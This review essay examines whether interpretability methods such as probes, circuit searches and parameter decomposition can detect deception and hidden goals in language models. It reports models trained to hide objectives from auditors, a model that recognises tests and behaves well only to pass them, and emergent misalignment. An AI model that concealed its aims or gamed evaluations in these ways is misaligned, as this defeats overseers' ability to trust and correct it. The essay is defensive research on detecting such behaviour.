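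Rare triggers are also a problem. The pieces and a remainder term add up to the model's weights, so the weights behind a trigger must be somewhere in the decomposition. But the method separates mechanisms by their effects on its training text. The researchers count a piece as in use only if its average importance is above one in a million. A piece fully important at only one token in ten million would fall below that threshold.

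The decomposition took a lot of computation for such a small model. It processed about 13 billion tokens, a quarter of the number used to train the model. Going by its listed dimensions, the network that estimates importance has about eight times as many parameters as the model it helps to explain, and nobody has explained how that network works.

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, demonstrate a more scalable approach on Qwen-3-8B, which is over 100 times larger. They tie each piece of a weight matrix to the activation features it reads or writes, and train the pieces to reconstruct the model's internal computation at that matrix. They use the method to recover mechanisms behind the indirect-object circuit. Tying the pieces to activation features helps choose between the many possible ways of splitting the same weights, but the result then depends on how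 well those features describe the model.

Researchers can also train a language model with most of its weights fixed at zero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which they can follow directly. As with the GPT-2 retrained for sparser attention, however, the explanation would describe the sparse model, which may work differently from an ordinary one.

### Where each approach remains local

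All of these approaches depend on data at some stage. Even WeightLens, which reads features from weights, uses transcoders trained on text. A phrase missing from that text may have no feature of its own.

| Approach | Inputs covered | Changes to several parts at once | Weak contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled or annotated graphs | The sampled prompts | Not tested when building the graphs | Mostly lost in pruning |
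| TWERA | The text used for the averages | Not tested | Ranked low |
| Addition circuit | All 10,000 sums | Tested for selected groups of features | Kept if the features are active on at least ten sums |
| WeightLens | Tokens that activate a feature in any context | Not tested | Excluded, because it keeps only unusually strong links |
| Stochastic decomposition and its 2026 successor | The text used for the decomposition | Tested for pieces marked as unimportant | Present in the weights, but possibly marked as unimportant |

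Parameter decomposition comes closest to giving explanations that still hold when several parts of the model are changed at once, but the model studied is small and the tests leave the important pieces in place. WeightLens depends least on a sample of prompts, but it describes only about a quarter to a third of the features in the two newer models. The addition circuit covers every input in its domain, which was possible only because the researchers could list them all.

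## Whether deception and goals are concentrated or spread out in a model

Researchers could check the addition circuit against every sum in its domain, but they can't list every situation in which a model might deceive someone, so they have to search a sample. Their chances of finding the mechanism depend on how the model implements the behaviour. A local search will probably find a few strong components, but it may miss a hundred weak ones that add up to the same effect. Studies of deception and goals have found both concentrated and spread-out mechanisms, partly because researchers looked for different things.

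### What an experiment can locate

An experiment on deception needs a definition that doesn't depend on knowing what a model intends. One workable definition is that a model deceives when it asserts something false in one situation but gives the correct information in a matched one, so ignorance can't explain the falsehood. Similarly, a model pursues a goal if its behaviour favours a particular outcome across varied situations, including some unlike those in its training.

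Suppose a model sells used cars, and its instructions mention that one car has been in an accident. The model tells its manager about the accident but tells a customer that the car has never been damaged. Researchers might locate:

- a representation, meaning activations that encode that the statement to the customer is false
- a switch, meaning whatever makes the model lie to the customer and not to the manager
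- the full computation, meaning everything the model does to choose a useful lie, keep it consistent with the rest of the conversation and put it into words.

Honest and deceptive models both need to distinguish true statements from false ones, so finding a representation of that distinction doesn't show that a model deceives. A single direction in the activations could switch deception on, even if the deception itself involves most of the model.

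### Probes for deception

The usual tool for finding a representation is a linear probe, a classifier that calculates a weighted sum of a model's activations. The weights define one direction in activation space. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect strategic deception, using activations from Llama-3.3-70B when it was instructed to be honest or deceptive. They then tested the probes on scenarios such as concealing insider trading. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) reports that the probes reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.999, which means a randomly chosen deceptive response would almost always score higher than a randomly chosen honest one.

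A single direction may not suit every kind of deception. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) improved AUROC by 0.032 with one general probe and by 0.108 with a probe matched to each type of deception. They chose the matched probes after seeing the results, which biases the second figure upward, but their tests on synthetic data suggest that a similar gain is possible when the type is known in advance.

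A probe can also measure something other than what its name suggests. In Jayabahu's experiment, the prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model should report it truthfully to an ally but give a rival the opposite. On ally trials, the true bit always equals the answer the model is supposed to give, so a probe fitted only on those trials could be tracking either one. On rival trials the two are always opposite, which means that for any such probe

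AUROC for the true bit + AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1

Jayabahu used rewards to train a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model to play this game, and it lied on every rival trial in the test. At the final layer, the ally-only probe scored 0.006 for the true bit and 0.994 for the prescribed answer. A second probe, fitted on both kinds of trial, recovered the true bit perfectly from the same activations, so the first probe's low score does not show that the model had hidden or erased the truth. The second probe had about twice as many training examples, so separating the true bit from the prescribed answer may not explain the whole improvement. The second probe may also have detected a copy of the bit from the prompt, and Jayabahu did not test whether the model uses that information.

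Refitting a probe for each new condition can also create differences. On one system prompt for Llama-3.1-8B, a refitted probe scored 0.080 on rival trials, while a probe carried over from another prompt scored 0.986. Both probes scored perfectly on ally trials.

### Why a readable direction does not reveal its causes

Even a probe that measures exactly what researchers want doesn't show how the model produced the signal. It gives the same reading whether one attention head wrote the whole signal or 200 heads each wrote a part so small that a search testing one head at a time would discard it.

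*Representation Without Control* (2026) points out that a direction can carry information about a variable without influencing the model's choices. Researchers test for influence by steering, which means adding the direction to the activations, or removing it, and measuring the change in behaviour. Steering provides stronger evidence than a probe alone, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, cautions that successful steering does not establish a mechanism, because one intervention may affect several features or work through an unintended pathway.

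### Heads that respond to false statements

Researchers can get closer to the signal's causes by tracing it to the attention heads that produce it. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, did this in twelve models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. In each model, Pandey ranked the heads by how much their output differed between true and false statements, and then by how much it differed between users with correct and mistaken opinions. Between 40% and 87% of the top heads appeared in both rankings, whereas only about one head would be shared by chance. Unrelated contrasts, such as sentiment, produced much less overlap.

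In Gemma-2-2B, 13 of the top 15 heads were shared. Setting the shared heads to zero raised the rate at which the model agreed with users' false claims from 28% to 81%. Its accuracy at judging statements hardly changed (69% to 70%). The heads evidently help the model resist a mistaken user, but other components must also carry the information needed to judge statements.

The evidence for concentration is weaker in larger models. In 70-billion-parameter models, restoring the outputs of the shared heads recovered the behaviour, while restoring those of random heads had almost no effect. But ablating the shared heads no longer had a clear effect, which Pandey attributes to redundancy, so an ablation study alone could have missed them. The number of shared heads is not evidence of concentration either, because Pandey set it in advance at roughly the square root of the total number of heads. That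 gives 15 for the smallest Gemma model and 72 for the largest models.

A model's behaviour can change while the representation remains, as happened between two versions of Llama. Llama-3.3-70B has the same base weights as Llama-3.1-70B but updated post-training. It agreed with false claims 3.5% of the time, down from 39%, while the number of shared heads among the top 72 fell only from 57 to 51. A researcher who found these heads would therefore learn little about how often a model gives in to its users.

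*Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026) reports a compact group of ten main deception features. Two of them, labelled "Obscuring information" and "secrets/confidentiality", had by far the most connections within the circuit. Suppressing this pair blocked deception more effectively than suppressing pairs of the other eight features (100% against an average of 45.8%), and boosting it produced deception more effectively (17.3% against 3.7%). Suppressing the pair seems to block deception better than boosting it produces deception, which suggests that deception also depends on something outside the pair.

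Stricter controls can test whether such effects are specific to deception. *The Point of No Return* (2026) selected heads involved in committing to a deceptive move in one game, then tested the same heads in four other environments. One control replaced the heads' activations with activations from other deceptive runs. If this suppressed deception as much as activations from honest runs did, the suppression would come from disrupting the heads rather than from supplying an honest signal.

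### Shared directions behind emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment occurs when training on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly on unrelated topics. *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (Soligo et al., 2025) found similar directions in models trained on different harmful datasets, and removing a direction taken from one model reduced misaligned behaviour in others. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reported that a single "misaligned persona" feature controls the effect. In both results, the direction or feature seems to act like a switch for misalignment, but this doesn't explain how a model composes a particular piece of harmful advice.

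Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for the heads behind such a direction. They fine-tuned three copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous recommendations about extreme sports. For each copy, they defined the direction as the average difference between the activations for misaligned and aligned responses. They then took 368 heads in the fine-tuned copy, inserted each head's output into the original model, and measured how far this moved the activations in that direction.

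Three heads ranked in the top five for all three copies. To test the importance of the top five heads in each copy, the researchers replaced these heads' outputs with those from the original model, and compared the effect with doing the same to ten random sets of heads from the same layers.

| Share of responses judged misaligned | Medical | Finance | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 38.9% | 50.7% | 41.7% |
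| Five selected heads replaced | 22.9% | 12.5% | 11.1% |
| Random heads replaced | 33.5% | 55.3% | 42.6% |

This is good evidence of partial concentration, although the test used only nine prompts, with 16 responses to each. On other prompts, fine-tuning moved the medical copy's activations towards its direction by 0.076 in cosine similarity, but the five selected heads together produced a shift of only 0.016, about 22% of the total. The heads' share was 48% for finance and 52% for sports. The rest must come from other components or combinations of them, and the fine-tuning had also changed the MLP layers.

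*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that emergent misalignment was highly sensitive to minor properties of the training data, and that the models' internal representations drifted back and forth regardless of whether the models were becoming more or less aligned. A direction shared by one set of fine-tuned models may therefore partly reflect how researchers prepared the data.

### A preference about time

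The clearest evidence of spread comes from a study of temporal preference, or how much weight a model gives to outcomes at different times. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) gave a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model choices such as whether innovation should aim for products this quarter or technologies that matter in 20 years. They used EAP-IG to score each head and neuron by its estimated effect on the choice.

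The median component had well below 0.1% of the total attribution, and even the highest-scoring ones had less than about 1%. The low median is weak evidence that the mechanism is spread out. The shares add up to 100%, so in any graph with more than 2,000 components the median must be below 0.1%, however concentrated the mechanism is, and this model has far more neurons than that. The low scores at the top and the lack of a natural cutoff in the ranking are better evidence of spread.

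Other methods gave a more localised result:

| Method | Units | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG | Individual heads and neurons | Many weak contributions, with the highest scores mostly in layers 21 to 35 |
| Activation patching | Whole attention or MLP layers | Largest effects from attention in layers 24 and 21 and the MLPs in layers 35 and 31 |
| Linear probes | The residual stream | Accuracy highest at layer 26, at 99.2% |
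| Steering | The residual stream | Most effective at layers 19 to 22 |

The first two results are compatible because they divide the model into different units. The patching experiment used 71 pairs of investment prompts, and the MLP in layer 35 had an effect of about 0.27. If 9,000 neurons shared that effect equally, each would contribute 0.00003. A mechanism can therefore be concentrated in a few layers and still be spread over thousands of neurons within them. The two experiments also used different prompts, but when the researchers applied EAP-IG to the investment prompts, it highlighted the same layers as patching. They leave open whether the spread among components is real or results from a limitation of the attribution method.

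Corrupting the most important layers had a larger effect than restoring them. Rios-Sialer and colleagues interpret this as redundancy, but redundant components normally show the reverse pattern, like the inputs to an OR gate. The result looks more like an AND gate, where every input is needed.

The probes and steering results also show that a preference can be easiest to read at one layer but easier to control at another. Steering at layer 22 multiplied the odds of a long-term answer by about 3.4, but it had much less effect at layer 26, where the probes were most accurate. These layers are not specific to time, since probes on layers 19 to 31 could also read an unrelated variable, the reliability of a chain of reasoning, with over 95% accuracy.

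A preference about time is at most a proxy for goal pursuit. A model pursuing a distant goal has to give later results some weight, but a model can also favour later payoffs without pursuing any goal. This model's preference did not reliably guide its choices. When only a six-month investment could pay out before the deadline, the model still chose the ten-year one about half the time, depending mainly on the order of the options.

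### Planning a rhyme and recognising a test

Planning is closer to goal pursuit, since a model has to represent a future result and act on it. Lindsey and colleagues found a small example of this in Claude 3.5 Haiku. After a line ending in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model began the next line. Suppressing those features and adding one for "green" changed how the line ended, but only when the researchers did this at the line break. The plan was therefore concentrated at one token position. They found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined, either because Haiku doesn't always plan or because the transcoder had no features for some of the words.

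Open models show a less consistent pattern. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* reports circuits for up to 100 rhyming couplets per model. The larger models had a recognisable rhyming circuit, but it became active near the end of the second line, and the models began that line with little planning. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) compared probes at the line break with probes at the first word of the new line. The line break's advantage grew from 0.11 in a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model to 0.38 in a 27-billion-parameter one. In the Qwen and Llama families, only the largest models had a clear advantage. The probes show that information useful for planning is present at the line break, but not that the model uses it to plan. Choosing a rhyme a few words ahead is also much simpler than pursuing a goal over a long conversation.

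Evaluation awareness, a model's internal distinction between tests and real use, could act as a switch for deception if a model behaved well only when it detected a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found a linear signal for this distinction in all six open models it examined, though the models mentioned it only some of the time and steering gave only limited control. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports an AUROC of up to 0.86 for probes that separate tests from real use. Steering an 8-billion-parameter model at several layers affected three different tasks, and one effect was a 7.5-percentage-point change in how often harmful requests succeeded. Steering in random directions did nothing. Steering towards "evaluation" made the model less safe, the opposite of what one would expect if it behaved well only during tests.

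Steering experiments can mistake the effect of one direction for that of another. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) points out that steering directions for many properties overlap with a direction for refusal. If steering changes both evaluation awareness and safety, the change in safety may come entirely from this overlap.

### Models with a hidden objective

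The closest studies to a search for a hidden goal use models that researchers have deliberately given one. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model on fictional documents about biases in reward models, the systems that score a language model's responses during training. They then trained the language model to exploit some of these biases and hide that it was doing so. It also began to exploit biases it had never been rewarded for exploiting, so it had learned a general objective and not just a list of habits.

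Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. The exercise prompted their search, so they did not first have to notice anything suspicious. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data all found the objective, using sparse autoencoders, behavioural tests and searches of the training data. The fourth could only query the model and did not find the objective.

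Lindsey and colleagues already knew the objective of the same model when they analysed it. They trained a 10-million-feature transcoder on data that included the fictional documents, and found a feature that responded almost exclusively to the fictional study and the biases it described. They presented 100 short questions and statements as dialogues between a user and an assistant. The feature was active in all 100 dialogues, but in only one of the same texts without the dialogue format. Several other features related to the biases were also active in many dialogues.

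The researchers tested these features on three biased behaviours. One was ending a poem with a verse about the poem itself, which the model had never been directly trained to do. Suppressing the bias features lowered the probability of starting this verse from about 48% to 12%. The other two appeared in an answer about law schools, where 42% of completions told the user to call 911 to report crimes and 56% encouraged voting. Suppression reduced these shares to 6% and 0%.

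The third behaviour was less concentrated. When asked for the best soup ingredient, the model answered "Chocolate", which reflected a bias that its training had directly rewarded. The bias features contributed only weakly to this answer. Several stronger pathways bypassed them and involved features for ordinary cooking ingredients, which had acquired direct links to "chocolate". Steering against the bias features still changed the answer to "vegetables", but this did not show that they were the main cause. The model evidently had both a general objective and a separate habit that served it. The graphs don't show what determines when the model exploits a bias, because they leave out the causes of its attention patterns.

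Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, recreated the model using Llama 3.3 70B. After training it to resist questioning, they could no longer get it to reveal its objective through conversation. They then used a general sparse autoencoder that had not been trained on the fictional documents, and examined the 20 features with the highest total activation at the start of the assistant's replies. One feature was active both on the documents and where the model exploited several different biases. But the researchers already knew the biases, and in the original Llama model the same feature responded to chemistry terms and other technical text. They are unsure whether the feature would have helped a team that didn't know what to look for.

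Concealing the objective may involve more features. *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession*, a small follow-up, found 43 features that differed reliably between replies concealing the objective and replies confessing it. Some seemed to come from the deceptive training, while others reflected existing language patterns. Averaging over whole conversations removed the difference.

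*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared auditing tools, none of them a circuit search, on a much larger set of 56 models. Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to a country, and had been trained not to admit it. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each tool, making ten guesses per run, and succeeded if any guess was right. With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which generated many varied text openings for the model to continue, raised this to 58%. Sparse autoencoders helped little, but the researchers applied them to only 50 generic prompts, which may not have triggered the behaviour.

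Models were also easier to audit when the researchers had trained them on documents describing the behaviour rather than on examples of it. Tools that examined the models' internals raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on one group of document-trained models, but made almost no difference on the models trained on examples. The model in the four-team exercise had also learned about its biases from documents, which may have made its objective easier to find.

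*Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that narrow fine-tuning produced the behaviours in these tests, and that it is unclear whether the tools would help as much with behaviours that arise naturally. Fine-tuning makes a limited change late in training, often through a small set of added weights. A goal acquired gradually during ordinary training could depend on many more of the model's components.

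## Does it follow that circuit searches would miss deception?

The argument that circuit searches would miss deception has four premises:

1. The computation behind deception or goal pursuit may be conditional on rare inputs, redundant, or spread over many weak components.
2. Circuit searches rank components by their effects near the intact model, on inputs that researchers choose.
3. Such rankings can miss components of that kind.
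4. Other checks may miss them too.

If all four are true, a search that finds no deception is weak evidence that the model contains none.

The premise about how models implement deception is only a possibility, and there are counterexamples. Anthropic described a fairly compact mechanism in November 2025. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 two-choice questions that researchers there gave it. When they added a statement suggesting that the user would use the answer to cause harm, accuracy fell to 48.1%. Features for detecting harm and features for refusal together reduced certain heads' attention to the correct option. Suppressing a single refusal feature restored accuracy to 93%.

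Haiku gave false answers to questions it could answer correctly in a matched situation, which is one workable definition of deception. But its accuracy was near 50%, which guessing would also produce, so the model may have failed to identify the right answer rather than selected the wrong one. The researchers also had two advantages that an ordinary search would lack. They knew which added sentence triggered the wrong answers, and their method explained attention. A graph with frozen attention would have left this mechanism out.

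### Lies that researchers have and haven't seen

A mechanism that changes a model's output has to be active when it does so. Suppose researchers have one transcript in which the model selling used cars lies to a customer about the accident, and a matched one in which it tells its manager the truth. Whatever causes the difference must be present in the activations of those two runs. If a search discarded a hundred weak contributions, the resulting circuit would not fully reproduce the model's behaviour in a confirmatory test. The researchers would have an incomplete explanation of the lie, but they would not conclude that the model had been honest.

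A circuit search is much less useful if nobody has seen the model lie. If the model lies only to customers who pay in cash, and no prompt in the dataset mentions cash, the mechanism may have no effect for the search to measure. Behavioural tests on the same prompts would miss the lie for the same reason. The harder problem may be finding a prompt that triggers the lie, and a more accurate circuit search would not solve it.

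Sometimes researchers have suitable prompts, but the model recognises them as tests. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a case in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass. Anthropic's researchers took the difference in activations between two prompts, one suggesting a test and the other a real user, and subtracted it while the model ran. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to roughly 8%.

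A circuit search on the original tests would have started from well-behaved answers. It might have found the features for recognising a test, but it could not have shown what the model would do without them. The steering experiment showed this by changing the model before measuring its behaviour, much as researchers found the backup name movers by first ablating the name movers. Google DeepMind cautions that it is hard to verify that the resulting change in behaviour comes from reduced awareness of the test rather than side effects of the intervention.

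A model can also produce a harmless-looking output for a harmful reason. For example, it might recommend a car that suits the customer, but do so partly because selling it serves a hidden goal. A search that works back from the recommendation would probably rank the car's price and condition above the hidden goal, and the recommendation would contain no false statement to prompt a closer look.

### Detecting a mechanism and removing it

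A dormant backup is mainly a problem for researchers who want to remove a behaviour. If a main circuit produces the lies and a backup would take over only after that circuit is ablated, researchers can detect the deception by finding the main circuit. But if they then ablated it, they might wrongly assume that the model was now honest. Testing the altered model on the same prompts would reveal the mistake, as long as the backup produced the lies on those prompts too.

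Redundancy among active mechanisms can make detection easier. Suppose three separate mechanisms can each make a model lie, and a search has an independent 50% chance of finding each one. It finds at least one 87.5% of the time, but all three only 12.5%. This calculation assumes that the three are not joined by an OR, which could make a search that tests one component at a time miss them all.

Self-repair usually leaves some signal. Even at the 70% repair that McGrath and colleagues measured in middle layers, ablating a component with a direct effect of 0.5 would lower the logit by 0.15, which is above a threshold of 0.02. Ablating a component with a direct effect of 0.05 would lower it by only 0.015, so the search would discard that component. Partial repair is therefore unlikely to hide a strong component, but it makes a mechanism made of many weak ones harder to find.

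Google DeepMind nevertheless says that near-complete reverse engineering seems far out of reach, partly because self-repair means "we can't get clean info from causal interventions". Rushing and Nanda were less worried about circuit searches, but the two views are compatible, because a full explanation also needs to get the size of each component's contribution right.

### Checks that do not need a circuit

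Probes and behavioural tests don't depend on a circuit search, so they could detect deception that a search misses. Nanda (2025), in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, suggests several ways to strengthen tests that use only a model's inputs and outputs, known as black-box methods:

- having another language model read the chain of thought (the reasoning that a model writes out before answering) for signs of bad intent
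- editing the chain of thought so that the model appears to have concluded that it is not in a test
- asking many copies of the model the same questions and looking for inconsistencies, while the copies cannot coordinate
- training the model further to be more forthcoming, or to hold misleading beliefs that could trick it into revealing itself
- setting up honeypots, which are situations that tempt the model to reveal its intentions.

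These methods also have weaknesses. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. As models write out less of their reasoning, a monitor that reads only the text will miss more of it.

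Black-box methods may also look better in research than they would in practice. One reader of *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* pointed out that companies put far more effort into making their products sound friendly than researchers put into their experimental models. A commercial model could therefore have learned to give reassuring answers about its goals, while its internals remained more informative than those answers.

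Other checks would plausibly miss some deception too. But a probe can fail because its training examples were unsuitable, while a circuit search can fail because its threshold was too high, so one may catch deception that the other misses. They are most likely to fail together when none of the prompts triggers the deception.

### How much a null result is worth

The value of a null result depends mainly on the detection rate, the share of real mechanisms the search would find. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 models contain a deceptive mechanism, a prior probability of 10%, and that the search produces no false positives. If it detects half of the mechanisms, it finds 50 and finds nothing in the other 950 models, of which 50, or about 5.3%, are deceptive. If it detects 90%, 10 of the remaining 910 models are deceptive, or about 1.1%.

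In general, with prior probability *p* and detection rate *d*,

probability after a null result = *p*(1 − *d*) / (*p*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *p*)

| Detection rate | Probability of deception after a null result |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 10% | 9.1% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 99% | 0.1% |

The assumption of no false alarms is generous, because a search could flag an honest model's representation of falsehood as deception. If the search wrongly flagged 20% of honest models and detected 50% of deceptive ones, the probability of deception after a null result would be 6.5% instead of 5.3%.

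The detection rate itself combines two chances. If a search can find a mechanism only on a prompt that triggers it, then

detection rate = chance that the prompts include a trigger × chance that the search finds the mechanism when they do

Suppose these chances are 20% and 90%. The detection rate is then 18%, and a null result leaves an 8.4% probability that the mechanism is present. A perfect circuit search would lower that probability only to 8.2%, while raising the chance of including a trigger to 90% would lower it to 2.1%. The formula doesn't cover every case, because a mechanism can leave traces on prompts where it does no harm, as the bias feature did in the model that Marks and colleagues trained.

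### Why nobody knows the detection rate for deception

To measure a detection rate, researchers need models they already know to be deceptive. They don't know which ordinary models are deceptive, and counting the mechanisms they have found leaves out the ones they missed. They can instead train a model to have a hidden goal, an approach Google DeepMind values because the researchers then know the right answer. The success rates in AuditBench are detection rates of this kind, but none of the tools it compared was a circuit search.

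A perfect record on a few planted goals would not be enough. If a search found the hidden goal in all of 14 unrelated models, its true detection rate could still be as low as 81%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is at least 99% would take about 300 models without a miss. Even then, the result would apply only to goals like the planted ones.

### Missing some mechanisms and missing deception in particular

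Circuit searches sometimes miss mechanisms that matter, as the backup name movers show. The claim that they systematically miss deception is much stronger. It would mean that they find deception less often than other behaviours, and that repeating the search doesn't help.

The difference matters for anyone who runs several searches. Suppose the probability of deception is initially 10%, and each search has a 50% chance of finding any deceptive mechanism, independently of the others. After five null results, the probability of deception falls to about 0.35%. Suppose instead that the search always finds half of all deceptive mechanisms and never finds the other half. The first null result lowers the probability to 5.3%, and the next four don't change it. A null result from an unrelated check, such as a probe that also detects half of all deceptive mechanisms, would lower it to 2.7%.

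To support the stronger claim, researchers could plant deceptive behaviours in some models and harmless ones, such as switching to French after a certain phrase, in others. They would need to match the two groups on how often the trigger occurs and how strongly the behaviour changes the output. If people who didn't know which models were deceptive found the harmless behaviours more often, that would be evidence of a systematic problem. The misses should also persist across different prompts, thresholds and kinds of ablation. The researchers should also confirm by intervention that the components the search missed cause the deception.

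The evidence from trained models doesn't show that circuit searches would miss deception. It includes both compact and diffuse mechanisms, and the clearest case of a diffuse one was a preference about time, not deception. Rare triggers and weak contributions would make a harmless behaviour just as hard to find.

Circuit searches would be more likely to systematically miss deception if training rewarded a model for hiding its computation from interpretability tools. Nanda thinks that even if models can't hide their computation, researchers can't reach very confident conclusions, because one set of activations represents many features at once and the best tools have inherent errors.

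### How far researchers want to rely on interpretability

The most ambitious hope for interpretability is that it could support general claims about what a model will never do. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes such a case in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) using jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety training. The number of possible jailbreaks is huge, and people can discover them only by trying them. Amodei argues that if researchers could look inside models, they might systematically block all jailbreaks and determine what dangerous knowledge a model has.

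The corresponding argument about deception is that a sufficiently sophisticated AI could tell its overseers whatever they want to hear, but would find it much harder to fake its internal processes. Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind and co-wrote several studies of patching and self-repair, used to believe that interpretability was the only realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. In his post, he now rejects that view and notes that Amodei's essay does not explicitly make that claim.

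Nanda argues that supporters of this view hold black-box methods to a standard that interpretability doesn't meet either. Researchers can find evidence for or against a particular hypothesis, but showing that a model has no circuit for deception is far harder, and it is unclear whether understanding 90%, 99% or 99.99% of the model would be enough. Nanda tentatively defines high reliability as a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe, and doubts that current research will achieve it for superintelligent systems by any method. The forecast excludes breakthroughs that large numbers of AI researchers might produce, which Nanda feels unable to predict.

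In the discussion below *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, one reader defended ambitious reverse engineering by proposing a way to avoid having to prove a negative. If researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out the rest, along with any deception it contained. Another reader replied that existing explanations account for perhaps 20% to 50% of the tiny parts of models that they cover. A further reply objected that the supposedly understood part might still contain something harmful, because researchers can misinterpret features.

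The proposal still seems far off. In the parameter decomposition by Bushnaq and colleagues, keeping only the important pieces made even a very small model clearly worse at predicting text. Substantial work on reverse engineering continues, however. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering*, an entry in a survey of AI safety research, estimates that it occupies the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time researchers.

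Some critics go further than Nanda. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, an earlier critique, argues that whatever people want to do with interpretability, they could probably do better without it, especially when the goal is to counter deceptive alignment. A deceptively aligned model only pretends to share its developers' aims. Another reader of Nanda's post favoured AI control, which aims to prevent a model from doing harm even if it is deceptive. Such safeguards don't require anyone to establish that a model is honest, so they rely less on a search finding no deception.

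Nanda's team at Google DeepMind took a middle course. It describes moving from complete reverse engineering to what it calls pragmatic interpretability, which means choosing a concrete task that can show whether a method works and trying the simplest methods first. It was disappointed by the progress of ambitious reverse engineering, including its own, but regards such work as "one bet among several" and cannot rule out that it would succeed with more time. The team wants to judge this work by its results on practical tasks instead of by how accurately it reconstructs a model's activations.

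In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda says that reverse engineering a model to be certain it contains no deception is a "pretty narrow" way for interpretability to be useful. He proposes investigating suspicious behaviour after someone has noticed it. For example, if a model puts a serious security flaw into monitoring code, researchers could work out whether it was confused or acting deliberately. Nanda's team found that sparse autoencoders were good at suggesting unexpected hypotheses, but that probes and steering worked better when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda said he was "a big convert to probes" and called for a portfolio of methods.

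Anthropic's interpretability team has also changed its focus, according to Lindsey. It used to work mainly on a long-term effort to understand neural networks fully, by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Over the past year it has moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One priority is to monitor activations directly for misaligned reasoning that a model doesn't write down. Another is to find the causes of unwanted behaviour that has already occurred, including cyber exploits against real people and systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions.

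These two priorities differ in how much they depend on finding the right prompt. An investigation of a known incident starts with the inputs that led to it, so a circuit search can at least examine a run in which the mechanism was active. Monitoring activations during ordinary use doesn't require anyone to guess a rare trigger in advance, but the monitor must be able to detect the signal when the trigger appears.
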